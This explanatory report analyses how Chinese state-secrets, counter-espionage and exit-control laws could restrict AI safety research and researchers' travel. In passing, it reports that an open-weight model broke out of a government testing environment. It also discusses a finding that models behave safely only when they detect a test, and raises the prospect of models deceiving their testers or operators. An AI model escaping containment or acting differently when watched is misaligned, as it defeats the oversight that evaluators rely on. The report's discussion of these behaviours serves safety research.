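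The export controls, like the travel curbs on leading staff, treat AI as strategic without making it secret. The first premise is therefore plausible for a programme with a military purpose, or for one whose model was far ahead of anything on the market, but weak as a prediction about Chinese frontier AI as a whole. Classifying the whole field would mean giving up the benefits of open release and imposing heavy losses on Chinese companies, when the state could instead classify one project and leave the rest of the industry alone.

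### Which safety work would reveal protected information

If the state did classify a programme, how much safety research it covered would depend on what each kind of work revealed about the secret model. The October draft is the best public indication of what officials want to protect. According to ChinaTalk, it covers weights, source code, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), architecture, and methods for training a model and running it efficiently. A classified programme would probably protect at least these, as well as its own goals.

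The draft also covers some protective tools. ChinaTalk lists detectors of AI-generated content among the controlled items, and in its October answers to reporters the commerce ministry mentioned AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers use. A safety purpose evidently does not exempt a technology from export control, and there is little reason to expect it to exempt one from classification.

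*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of safety research by whether cooperation with a rival state would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create openings for sabotage. It rates verification methods (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols as easier to cooperate on than evaluations and shared infrastructure. The paper is not about Chinese secrecy law, but a secrecy officer would worry about much the same leaks.

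The following table applies that reasoning to five kinds of safety work. The sorting is an inference.

| Kind of work | What it could reveal about a secret model | What could stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Its abilities and weak points | Test methods, and results on open models |
| Methods for making models controllable | How the programme trains it, and what it is meant to do | General algorithms and monitoring tools |
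| Interpretability | Its weights and architecture | Tools, and findings on open models |
| General theory | Usually nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Governance studies | The programme's plans and chain of command | Work based on public sources |

**Evaluation results** would be the most likely to become secret. The results of testing whether a model can attack computer networks would show a rival what the model can do, and designing the test may require sensitive knowledge of the networks. Bucknall and colleagues also point to elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model. Asking early models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, so a technique that helps a tester measure a model can also help a rival improve one. Tests for false or biased answers are less sensitive, but they could still expose a secret model's weak points. Research on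 making tests more reliable could stay public, because it need not involve any particular system.

**Methods for making models controllable** would probably be partly public and partly secret. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. A programme would therefore have the same reason to hide an improved version as to hide any other training method. The programme's instructions on whom the model should obey and what it should refuse could also reveal what the state wanted the model for. Bucknall and colleagues think it is less risky to cooperate on evaluating the systems that monitor a model from outside. Researchers could develop many of those systems on open models.

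**Interpretability** research examines a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its answers. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess it, but a researcher who explained which internal components made a secret model refuse a request would be describing its weights or architecture, both of which the programme would want to protect. She could still publish the software she used and demonstrate it on an open model, but only people inside the programme could check whether the result carried over to the secret model.

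**General theory** is the easiest research to keep open. A proof about when an AI system has a reason to mislead its operators, for example, does not depend on any one system's weights. Theory could still become sensitive when researchers apply it. Bucknall and colleagues note that formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets a specification, can uncover properties its developers did not know about.

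Governance studies can mostly rely on laws, standards and company policies that are already public. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols low-risk because they mainly contain what all sides already know. But a study of how a secret programme decides when to halt training would describe the programme's own plans and procedures. Researchers who advise the government might know such details but be unable to use them.

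The second premise is therefore true of most safety work on the secret model itself, but not of much other safety work. A programme could in principle publish a general safety method while keeping secret the model its staff used to develop it. But the work most likely to become secret is also the most informative about the dangers of the newest systems. A country could keep publishing good theory and test methods while telling the public nothing about how its most capable model behaves.

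### Joining the programme or losing access

Reuters' account of the lithography project shows how a secret programme can recruit people. Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes that employ thousands of engineers. In a recruitment drive that began in 2019, China offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at three to five million yuan, roughly $420,000 to $700,000. The Shenzhen project also employs about 100 recent graduates to take components apart and work out how to rebuild them. An AI programme with that kind of money could easily outbid the few employers that now pay for safety research in China, though it is less clear that it would hire many safety researchers.

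Joining an AI programme would not guarantee a safety tester full access either. If the programme isolated its teams, as Huawei reportedly does, she might receive a finished model without its training records, and the engineers who could fix a fault might never see her results.

The harm to researchers outside the secret programme would depend on how far its model was ahead of the open ones. They would lose little if the gap were small, because many faults appear in several generations of models and can be studied in any of them. A większy gap would be more serious, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. Outside researchers could then spend years on problems the programme had already solved and miss the ones it was facing.

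Some researchers are already partly cut off from the most capable models without any classification. Alibaba and ByteDance keep their top models closed, and Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. University researchers without that hardware have to use smaller models or pay for access through a company's service, which usually doesn't let them see the weights.

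A programme could also offer researchers something between joining and losing access. It could hire a university group for one classified test without restricting the group's other work, or give outside researchers supervised access to a model without handing over the weights. Whether a programme would use these options probably depends on how much its managers valued outside criticism, and the precedents provide little evidence about that.

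### Whether secrecy would make AI safer

The case against secrecy is that it would cut safety researchers off from the people who could check their work. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. No foreign institute could run such a test on a classified Chinese model, and a Chinese university would need clearance. Bucknall and colleagues argue that if states develop verification tools in the open and pay people to find flaws, somebody is more likely to notice a hidden backdoor. They do not discuss a classified Chinese programme, so applying their argument to one is an inference.

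A defender of secrecy could reply that a state that wants controllable AI has good reason to fund safety research itself, because a model that deceives its operators endangers the government that owns it. Researchers inside a secret programme could also have computing power, weights and training records that outsiders lack. Xi ended his July speech with a call for better measures against loss of control, and in November an official of China's economic planning agency said that the country intended to build security measures into AI development. But neither of them argued for secret safety research, so this argument is also an inference from their stated aims.

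It also depends on what officials mean by "control". Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. He cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who notes that "control" in Xi's speech covers more than preventing AI systems from going rogue. A programme could spend heavily on making a model obedient and politically reliable without looking hard for signs that it was deceiving its testers. Outside researchers would have no way to tell which kind of safety work the programme was funding.

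The other argument for secrecy is that it slows the spread of dangerous capabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson defended the ministry's export controls this way, saying that tools for generating malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be strong enough to do real harm. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies.

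This is a good argument for withholding some weights and attack tools, but a much weaker one for classifying safety research in general. Alibaba kept its weights private and Tencent removed cyber functions without either model becoming a state secret. Secrecy is more useful when a finding would directly enable misuse, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. The Beijing researcher's result is a hard case because publishing it would tell attackers that dangerous requests work better when they do not look like a test, but other developers may need it to find and fix the fault in their own models.

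## Espionage law and information that is not formally classified

A Chinese researcher can break the law by sharing results that nobody has classified. Institutions must protect "work secrets", official matters below the level of a state secret. The Criminal Law punishes people who illegally supply "intelligence" (*qingbao*) to foreigners, even if it is not marked secret. Since 2023, the Counter-espionage Law has also covered other documents and data that relate to national security and interests. The penalty for sending a test log abroad can therefore range from a reprimand to a long prison term, depending on how the authorities categorise the log.

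### Work secrets

Article 64 of the State Secrets Law requires state bodies and related units to protect information they produce or obtain while performing their functions if it is not a state secret but leaking it would have adverse effects. The harm does not have to involve national security, so a test report that would only embarrass a ministry might qualify. The article leaves the details to separate rules.

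The European Chamber of Commerce in China and Taiwan's government criticised the term as vague, and some foreign lawyers shared the concern. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define work secrets. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) argues that the law remains ambiguous, which gives the government discretion in prosecution and enforcement.

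Others thought the critics had misread Article 64. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar who translates Chinese laws, thought it was aimed mainly at people inside the state. Geotechnopolit took the same view in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, pointing out that the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required officials to keep work secrets. Geotechnopolit compared work secrets to "controlled unclassified information", an American category for sensitive government material that is not classified, but accepted that the new article had made the law more ambiguous and urged the drafters of later rules not to extend the duty to ordinary citizens and businesses.

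The later rules support Daum and Geotechnopolit on who must keep work secrets, but they do little to reduce the vagueness. Under Article 73 of the State Council's 2024 regulation, central state bodies define the work secrets in their own fields and file the lists with the secrecy administration, but they are not required by the article to publish them. If a breach of the rules causes a serious leak, the managers and staff directly responsible face discipline. The article sets no prison term and no penalty for outsiders.

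Still, the duty to keep work secrets extends beyond the civil service, because the regulation applies to state bodies and to any unit involved with state secrets. That could include a university with a single classified contract. The regulation does not seem to cover a private company that has never handled a state secret. Morrison Foerster likewise expects the 2024 amendments to affect mainly government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. Safety researchers at universities and state-backed laboratories are therefore more likely than those at private developers to have to keep work secrets.

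Work secrets can also keep a document out of public view after officials have declassified it. The Henan provincial government's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, requires institutions to treat a declassified matter as a work secret if it meets the conditions for one. Publishing it then requires a confidentiality review and the consent of the body that first classified it. These rules apply only in Henan, but the national 2025 classification rules also require an institution to review its own declassified material before publishing it, and to get the originator's consent before publishing anyone else's. A test report could therefore stop being a state secret at its yearly review but remain unavailable to other researchers.

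### Who can commit espionage, and for whom

Under Chinese law, an act can be espionage even if no spy agency is involved. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lists five kinds of espionage, plus "other espionage activities", and only two of the five concern work for spy organisations. One covers any activity that endangers national security, if a spy organisation or its agent carries it out, instigates it, pays for it or colludes in it. The other covers joining such an organisation, accepting a task from it or going over to it, even if the person passes on no information.

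The clause that matters most to researchers applies to all other foreign institutions, organisations and individuals, and covers stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing protected information. A foreign university or company can therefore be the recipient in an espionage case, even if it has no link to an intelligence service. The two remaining kinds of espionage are informing an enemy of targets and carrying out cyberattacks on state bodies, units that handle secrets, or key infrastructure.

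The State Council's *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则* (2017), which implemented the earlier version of the law, defines foreign organisations to include their branches in China, and foreign individuals to include anyone living in China without Chinese nationality. Handing a file to an American postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua can therefore raise the same legal question as emailing it to California. The Ministry of State Security, not the researcher, decides which organisations are spy organisations and who their agents are.

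The clause on other foreigners covers a Chinese citizen if a foreigner instigated or funded her conduct, or if she acted "in collusion" with one. Under the 2017 rules, collusion includes planning or carrying out espionage jointly with a foreigner, and making contact with a foreigner and getting support or help to carry it out. This definition is partly circular because it presupposes that the activity is espionage, but it does mean that an ordinary friendship or joint paper is not collusion in itself.

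Article 4 has no general requirement that a person intended to harm China. Article 54 punishes people who give a spy information, money, technology or other support only if they know about the espionage. Article 4 leaves much more to investigators' judgement of whether providing the information was "illegal" and whether there was collusion. A wish to make AI safer would not be a defence under either article.

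### What the 2023 revision added

The 2014 law already counted supplying foreigners with state secrets or intelligence as espionage. The revision added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". This official English translation is slightly broader than the Chinese, which says "national security *and* interests". JURIST's *China lawmakers broaden scope of anti-espionage laws* (2023) leaves out intelligence when it describes the old law, which makes the change look larger than it was.

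"Data" was a new term in this part of the law, as Mondaq's *Data Protection And Cybersecurity Alert* (2023) points out. The term clearly covers model weights and test logs, whether or not anyone has written them up, but it is unclear which data bear on national security and interests. Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) warned companies that the law left key terms undefined. The National Security Law of 2015 does define national security, but so broadly, including sustainable development and "other major national interests", that it hardly narrows the question.

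According to Stratfor, earlier Communist Party documents included economic, political and ideological security in these concepts, along with the preservation of China's technological edge. On that view, data from a leading AI model would often qualify, since a rival might use them to catch up. CISTEC, a Japanese information centre on export controls, thinks that officials could apply the Counter-espionage Law using the examples of "important data" in a recommended national standard (*最近の中国の「国家安全」関連動向について*, 2025). "Important data" is a category from China's data security rules. The examples would give researchers a more concrete guide, but the law doesn't tie its own wording to the standard.

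The new category, other documents and data, is in one respect wider than intelligence. Intelligence must be unpublished, or a matter that should not be public under regulations, but Article 4 sets no such condition for the new category. As worded, it could even cover a compilation of public sources. Providing the material would still have to be illegal, and it is hard to see how sending a colleague a set of published papers would be illegal without some other breach.

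The new category is weaker in criminal cases. The Counter-espionage Law leaves criminal punishment to the Criminal Law, whose main offence of supplying information abroad still covers only state secrets and intelligence. Someone who illegally provides "other data" can therefore face an administrative penalty under the 2023 law, but to convict them of that offence, prosecutors must show that the data were also state secrets or intelligence. This limit gives researchers less protection because intelligence is defined broadly.

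### Inspection, questioning and the duty to report

State security officers can examine a researcher's laptop without first opening a criminal case. Under Article 25, officers on a counter-espionage assignment can inspect the electronic devices and programs of "relevant" people and organisations, who need not be suspects. The officers must show their work certificates and have approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above. Under Article 26, they can also read and take documents and data with the same level of approval. The people concerned must cooperate, but the officers may not go beyond what the assignment requires.

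Officers can also summon a person they think has broken the law and question her for up to eight hours, or up to 24 in a complex case that may lead to administrative detention or involves a suspected crime. They may not summon her repeatedly without a break. They must tell her family why they have summoned her, unless they cannot reach the family or think that telling them might hinder the investigation. During an espionage investigation, officers can search people and premises, look into suspects' finances, and seize or freeze property. They can also use technical surveillance after "strict approval formalities", which the law does not describe. The same law provides for exit bans.

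Article 36 could affect material that researchers have already put online. When state security officers find a risk that online information involves espionage, they notify the responsible departments, which can order an internet company to stop transmission, delete content or close a website. If the matter is urgent and could cause serious harm, state security can give some of these orders directly. A company could therefore have to take down a shared folder of test results before anyone had decided whether the results were intelligence.

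Every citizen and organisation must promptly report espionage that they discover. The definition of espionage is so broad that a colleague who sees an email to a foreign university may not know whether it counts. Article 60 punishes a person who knows that someone else is committing criminal espionage and refuses to provide information when investigators ask, but it doesn't punish failure to report alone. Still, the law promises rewards for reporting and makes employers responsible for preventing espionage among their staff. An employer that neglects this duty can receive a warning or public criticism if harm results, so its managers have a reason to report doubtful cases.

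For espionage that does not amount to a crime, the National People's Congress text allows state security to impose these penalties without a trial:

- For an individual, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, together with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or the fine alone.
- For an organisation, a warning and a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or the fine alone. State security can also recommend that the responsible regulator suspend its business or revoke its licence.
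- For unlawfully obtaining or holding state secrets, a warning or up to ten days' detention.
- For a foreigner, an order to leave China. A foreigner whom the ministry deports may not return for ten years.

If the illegal gains reach the ordinary maximum fine, the fine becomes one to five times those gains. Anyone who knowingly helps an individual commit espionage faces the same penalties as that individual.

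Before imposing a penalty, officers must tell the person the facts and reasons and hear her defence. She can ask for an official review within 60 days of the decision, and can sue within 15 days of the review's result. By then she may already have served the detention. People who give themselves up can receive a lighter punishment or none, which gives a worried researcher some reason to come forward early, but doing so means admitting to espionage before anyone has decided whether the law covers her data.

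### The criminal offences

Five articles of the Criminal Law matter here. FAS's *Chinese Intelligence-Related Legal Documents*, a collection from the Federation of American Scientists, includes the offence of espionage, and CYRILLA's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* gives an English text of the offence of supplying secrets or intelligence abroad. The main rules are these:

| Article | Conduct | Prison terms |
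|---|---|---|
| 110 | Joining a spy organisation, accepting a task from it or its agent, or pointing out targets to an enemy | 10 years to life; 3 to 10 years in minor cases |
| 111 | Stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation or person | 5 to 10 years; 10 years to life in especially serious cases; up to 5 years in minor ones |
| 219-1 | The same acts with trade secrets | Up to 5 years; 5 years or more in serious cases |
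| 282 | Obtaining state secrets by theft, spying or purchase | Up to 3 years; 3 to 7 years in serious cases |
| 398 | Leaking state secrets, deliberately or through negligence, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years; 3 to 7 years in especially serious cases |

Article 110 of the Criminal Law defines espionage more narrowly than the 2023 Counter-espionage Law does. Sending data to an ordinary foreign university is not espionage under Article 110, although it may be under the 2023 law. Prosecutors would normally have to use Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which doesn't require collusion, so a researcher who sends a file abroad can commit this offence even if the recipient never asked for it.

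Article 282 also sets a maximum sentence of three years for unlawfully holding material at the top two secrecy levels and refusing to explain its source and purpose. Article 398 is mainly for officials, but courts can apply it to other people. It is the only one of the five that expressly covers negligence, but it protects only state secrets, so someone who carelessly leaks unclassified test logs does not commit this offence.

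### What counts as intelligence

The Supreme People's Court defined intelligence in its *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), which took effect in January 2001. Under Article 1, intelligence means matters that bear on national security and interests and that either are not yet public or, under the relevant regulations, should not be made public. Information can meet this definition without having been classified or put on a list. Almost any unpublished research result counts as not yet public, so the outcome usually depends on whether it bears on national security and interests.

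A work secret can also be intelligence, in which case sending it abroad can bring heavier penalties than those in the rules on work secrets. An unpublished ministry report on the weaknesses of AI systems in power stations, for example, could be both a work secret and intelligence. An official who left it on a train would face discipline at most for leaking a work secret, but one who sent it to a foreign analyst could be prosecuted under Article 111.

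Under the interpretation, the sentence also depends on the type of information. Supplying one top secret item, or three at the middle level, carries ten years to life in prison. Supplying one item at the middle level, or three at the lowest, carries five to ten years. Supplying intelligence, or one secret at the lowest level, ordinarily counts as a minor case, with a maximum of five years. But for intelligence, the court can impose more than five years if the leak does serious harm, and more than ten if the harm is especially serious. It can impose the death penalty if the harm to the country is especially grave and the circumstances are especially bad.

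Article 5 of the interpretation removes much of the protection that a missing secrecy mark might offer. If someone "knows, or should know" that an unmarked matter bears on national security and interests and illegally supplies it to a foreigner, the court must convict them of supplying state secrets, not just intelligence. The article may have been meant for secrets that someone forgot to mark, but its wording isn't limited to them. A researcher cannot rely on an honest belief that a file was harmless if the court thinks she should have known otherwise.

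Under Article 6, sending state secrets or intelligence abroad over the internet falls under Article 111 of the Criminal Law. Publishing state secrets online falls under Article 398 if the circumstances are serious, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The rule on online publication does not mention intelligence. As written, Article 6 therefore treats a private email to one foreign colleague more severely than a public post that the colleague could read. A prosecutor might still argue that posting on a foreign website supplies the information abroad.

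The secrecy administration strongly influences the outcome of a case, because investigators and courts consult it about intelligence as well as state secrets. Under the State Council's regulation, it has 30 days to answer and can extend this by another 30, not counting time spent consulting experts. The regulation lets investigators and courts request this assessment but gives no such right to the accused. The official lists help identify state secrets, but they are much less useful for intelligence, which by definition need not appear on one.

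### Prosecutions of scientists and engineers

Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, went to prison in China over information whose classification was disputed. He had helped the American consultancy IHS buy a database on Chinese oil wells. Police detained him in 2007, and in July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years for offences involving state secrets. His supporters said that the database had been commercially available and that officials classified it only after the purchase. He lost his appeal in 2011, and China released and deported him in 2015.

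Xue's case is a closer precedent for AI researchers than a case of spying for a foreign government. He dealt with technical data for a business, and the court still treated the data as a matter of state security. But buying a large dataset on a strategic industry is different from asking a colleague to check an experiment, and the case predates both the current State Secrets Law and the Counter-espionage Law.

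CISTEC describes two more recent cases of Japanese citizens. A court sentenced a man who had long worked in the chemical industry to 12 years in prison for spying. A woman who had travelled to China on business received six years for espionage, although the information involved was not a state secret. Her case suggests that a conviction does not require the information to be formally classified. Neither case shows how a court would treat a Chinese scientist who shared results with a foreign university, and the man's work in the chemical industry does not prove that the charge concerned his technical work.

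The officially reported cases involving Chinese engineers are more extreme. In April 2016, state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician who had worked at a research institute in Sichuan, to death for selling more than 150,000 secret documents to a foreign intelligence service. In March 2025, the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former research institute engineer, identified only as Liu, for selling secrets to foreign spy agencies. According to the official accounts, both men took copies of secret material and sold them, so their cases provide little evidence of the risk to a researcher who shares unclassified findings openly.

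Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts. Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors. When the defendant is a foreigner, diplomats and relatives can often confirm the detention and the sentence, as they did for Xue, but they usually cannot see the evidence. The public account of Liu's case does not name his institute or the foreign agencies, so outsiders cannot check whether the material was secret or how much harm it did. The ministry publishes cases to warn people, and has little reason to choose doubtful ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the known cases how often investigators pursue scientists over ordinary exchanges, or how often they drop such cases.

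No publicly known prosecution concerns AI safety research. Because such trials are closed, this is only weak evidence that none has taken place, but it is consistent with how much Chinese researchers still publish and how many papers they write with foreign colleagues.

### Emailing the test logs in version B

Suppose that in version B, where the model is private and unclassified, the Beijing researcher emails her unpublished test logs to a colleague at a foreign university so that he can check her analysis. She has not asked the company.

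Her most immediate problem would probably be with the company. She has broken her confidentiality agreement, and if the logs are trade secrets, she may also have committed an offence under Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law. The logs could well be trade secrets, since they are unpublished, the company protects them, and a competitor might pay to learn where the model fails. The maximum sentence is five years unless the circumstances are serious. The offence requires no link to national security, so it may be easier to prove than supplying intelligence.

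The Counter-espionage Law would be harder to apply. Her colleague is a foreign individual and the logs are data, but investigators would also have to conclude that the logs bear on national security and interests, that she provided them illegally, and that she colluded with him or that he instigated or funded what she did. The breach of contract might help them show illegality. Emails in which he asked for the logs, or a grant from his university that paid for the tests, might help them show collusion or funding. If she sent the file unprompted, that part of the case would be weaker.

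Under Article 111, a prosecutor would have to show that the logs were intelligence, but would not need to prove collusion. The logs are unpublished, so the only doubt would be whether they bear on national security and interests. The prosecution could argue that the model is one of China's best, that state bodies may come to depend on it, and that an attacker could learn from the logs how to word a dangerous request. Her lawyer could answer that the fault is common, that researchers elsewhere have published similar findings, and that developers in other countries need the same information to fix their own models. The defence would be weaker if the logs included prompts that reliably made the model help with a cyberattack than if they contained only harmless examples.

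The two sides would also argue about what she should have known. Her case is stronger because the logs have no secrecy mark and Chinese groups openly publish on the same kind of fault. It would be weaker if the company had warned that the model was subject to export controls, or if officials had told her to get permission before travelling abroad. Either could persuade a court that she had reason to ask before sending the logs, though neither would make them a state secret.

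If the court accepted that the logs were intelligence and found no serious harm, the maximum sentence would be five years. It would rise to ten if the secrecy administration decided the logs were a mid-level state secret. If investigators thought the logs concerned national security but did not pursue prosecution, she could face up to 15 days' detention. They might also decide the matter was purely commercial and leave it to the company. The published law allows each of these outcomes, and no known case is similar enough to show which is most likely.

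She could reduce the risk by sending just the general finding that some models behave safely only when they detect a test. That reveals little about this model, and her colleague could look for the same fault in an open model, but he could not check her actual result without the logs. Getting the company's written consent would answer the trade secret charge and make providing the logs look less illegal, but a company cannot decide on the state's behalf that its data have no bearing on national security.

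## Travel and passport controls on AI staff

A Chinese AI researcher may need permission to travel abroad, or may be unable to go at all, for any of four reasons: her post gives her access to state secrets, her employer keeps her passport, a state body has issued an exit ban against her, or officials have told her privately that she must ask before each trip. Published law covers secret-related posts and exit bans in some detail, but the controls that journalists reported at private AI companies in 2026 seem to rest on unpublished instructions.

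The controls work independently, so permission under one does not lift another. They compare as follows:

| Control | Legal basis | Who decides | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit approval for secret-related personnel | State Secrets Law and its 2024 implementing regulation | The body with authority over the person's appointment or foreign travel, after the employer gives an opinion | While in the post, and during the separation period afterwards | Compensation for restricted rights, but no specific appeal |
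| Passport held by the employer | Personnel rules in the state sector; unclear in private firms | Employer | Until the employer returns it | Internal request |
| Exit ban on general security grounds | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | Departments of the State Council | No stated limit | Written notice of remedies, with a security exception |
| Exit ban under espionage law | Counter-espionage Law, Article 33 | Ministry of State Security, or provincial state security for suspects | "A certain period"; no stated limit for suspects | Same |
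| Exit ban over export controls | State Council Order No. 841, Article 4 | Commerce ministry and other State Council departments | No stated limit | Same |
| Approval list | Unknown | Unnamed government agencies | Unknown | Unknown |

### Posts with access to state secrets

Secret-related personnel are people whose posts give them access to state secrets. The State Secrets Law sorts them into core, important and general grades according to how much secrecy the post involves. The status depends on the post, so a safety tester working on a classified model would have it, but a colleague running the same tests on an open model would not.

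Under the State Council's 2024 regulation, an employer must identify its secret-related posts and vet candidates before appointing them. Candidates must answer truthfully, and their former employers, their universities and the authorities where they live must cooperate if asked. The employer can also ask the police and state security for help. Candidates who fail cannot take the post, and the employer must periodically repeat the vetting for those who pass. The regulation does not list grounds for failure, but years in a foreign laboratory could plausibly count against a candidate.

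Private companies can have secret-related posts too. A company that takes on classified work must have existed in China for at least a year, have no criminal record and have had no leak in the past year. It must normally use only Chinese citizens for the work. Weapons research and the integration of classified computer systems also require a special secrecy licence. An AI developer could therefore create secret-related posts by accepting one government contract, without changing the status of its other staff.

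People in these posts sign a secrecy undertaking and need exit approval for every trip. The employer's personnel department and secrecy office give their opinions, then the body with authority over the person's appointment or foreign travel decides. Under the State Secrets Law, that body must refuse if it believes the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Approved travellers must attend secrecy training before they leave and report on relevant matters while abroad.

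A researcher with approval to travel still needs separate permission to take secret material out of the country, and top secret material cannot leave unless another state rule allows it. If the Beijing researcher in version C, where the model is classified, received approval to attend a meeting abroad, she would still have to leave the project's test logs at home.

The restrictions continue after she leaves the post. The employer interviews her about her duties, collects secret documents and devices, closes her accounts and has her sign a second undertaking. It also sets the length of her separation period, during which secrecy rules limit where she can work and travel. The regulation gives no minimum or maximum. If she leaves without permission, or seriously breaks the rules during the separation period, the employer must report her to the secrecy administration. When the period ends she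 can travel normally, but she must still keep any secrets that remain classified.

A foreign university might not hold a job open for an AI researcher through a separation period of even a year or two, and her knowledge of the newest models would go out of date. The regulation requires employers to compensate people whose secrecy duties limit their rights, on terms set by other state rules. It provides no specific procedure for challenging a refused trip.

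The 2010 state secrets law already required people in secret-related posts to get approval before leaving the country. Its article on the separation period, which begins when they leave such a post, restricted the jobs they could take but did not mention travel, so the explicit limit on leaving the country during that period was new in 2024. Zhang, in *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision*, described both travel rules as part of the 2023 draft revision. The rules apply to anyone in a secret-related post, including people at companies, and not only to the "state employees" Zhang mentioned.

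### Passports held by employers

In much of the Chinese state sector, employees hand their passports to their employer and need official approval to get them back for travel. Human Rights Watch reports that this was long common for senior officials and has spread to lower-ranking staff, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say the practice prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets, but it covers many people who have never had access to such secrets. A safety researcher at a public university could therefore be subject to it whatever her research topic.

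The practice is less common at private companies. In 2025, The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported, citing insiders, that DeepSeek employees working on AI models had to surrender their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this, or how many people it affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, about 200.

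China's Passport Law forbids any organisation or individual to withhold a passport unlawfully, so a private company that took its employees' passports on its own initiative, without their genuine consent, would have a weak legal defence. If the authorities had told the company to take them, an employee would probably need to know which body gave the instruction, and under what power, before she could challenge it.

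Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish passport custody from an exit ban. Failing to get an employer's approval, or to return a passport to the employer's safe, is generally an internal matter. Border officers can enforce a ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration service. A researcher whose employer has approved her trip and returned her passport may still discover at the airport that a ministry has barred her from leaving.

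An employer that holds a researcher's passport can stop a trip without an exit ban. The decision may fall to a manager who gains nothing from a successful trip but could be blamed if it leads to a leak. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the Financial Times that such managers may become more reluctant to release passports or approve travel, according to Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks*. He expected a gradual return to a system in which foreign travel depends more on administrative approval.

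The state can also refuse to issue a passport. Human Rights Watch cites Article 13 of the Passport Law, which lets the authorities reject applicants whose departure they think would harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests.

### Exit bans before September 2026

Even before the latest rules, officials had broad powers to stop a researcher at the border. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets them bar citizens who may endanger national security and interests from leaving China. The person need not have broken any rule, and the article sets no limit on how long the ban can last.

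Human Rights Watch argues that this wording falls short of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified. The treaty lets a state limit the right to leave for national security, but only if the limit is necessary and the least restrictive measure available. In Human Rights Watch's view, the authorities must also specify how a person's departure would threaten security.

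Article 33 of the Counter-espionage Law also lets the Ministry of State Security bar a citizen from leaving China "for a certain period" if it believes her departure could endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Under the same article, provincial and higher state security offices can have the immigration service stop anyone they suspect of espionage from leaving. The law defines espionage broadly enough to include some dealings with ordinary foreign institutions. Investigators can therefore keep a researcher in China before anyone has decided whether the data she shared were protected.

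The best-known exit bans in Chinese AI concern Manus, a developer of AI agents that started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for about $2 billion, but in April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus' co-founders from leaving China while investigating the sale, according to a May Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Macau Daily Times, also citing the Financial Times, names the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and mentions other senior managers.

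Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes the founders as "temporarily barred", which suggests that the bans have ended, but it gives no dates. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* that Manus had become independent of Meta again by August. Manus has since raised more than $500 million in a round led by two China-focused investment firms, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*, which relays CNBC's reporting.

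The Manus bans came months before Order No. 841 took effect, so officials must have used an older power, which none of these reports identifies. The bans targeted people at the centre of a large foreign takeover, a very different situation from a researcher presenting a paper. But they show that the state was willing to keep AI executives in the country over a commercial transfer of technology.

### State Council Order No. 841

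Order No. 841, signed by Premier Li Qiang, gives the authorities a more specific ground for exit bans in technology cases. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced the order on 31 July, and it has been in force since 15 September. Most of its 19 articles cover other matters, such as tourist safety warnings, foreigners' visas and the agencies that help people emigrate.

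Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. Article 4 lets officials bar Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds:

- **Immigration offences:** a person who has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for crossing the border illegally, can face a ban of six months to three years.
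- **Conduct abroad:** a person who has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests can face a ban of six months to three years from the date of return.
- **Export controls and technology trade:** a person who has violated rules on export control, technology imports and exports "or other regulations", in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, can face a ban with no stated maximum.

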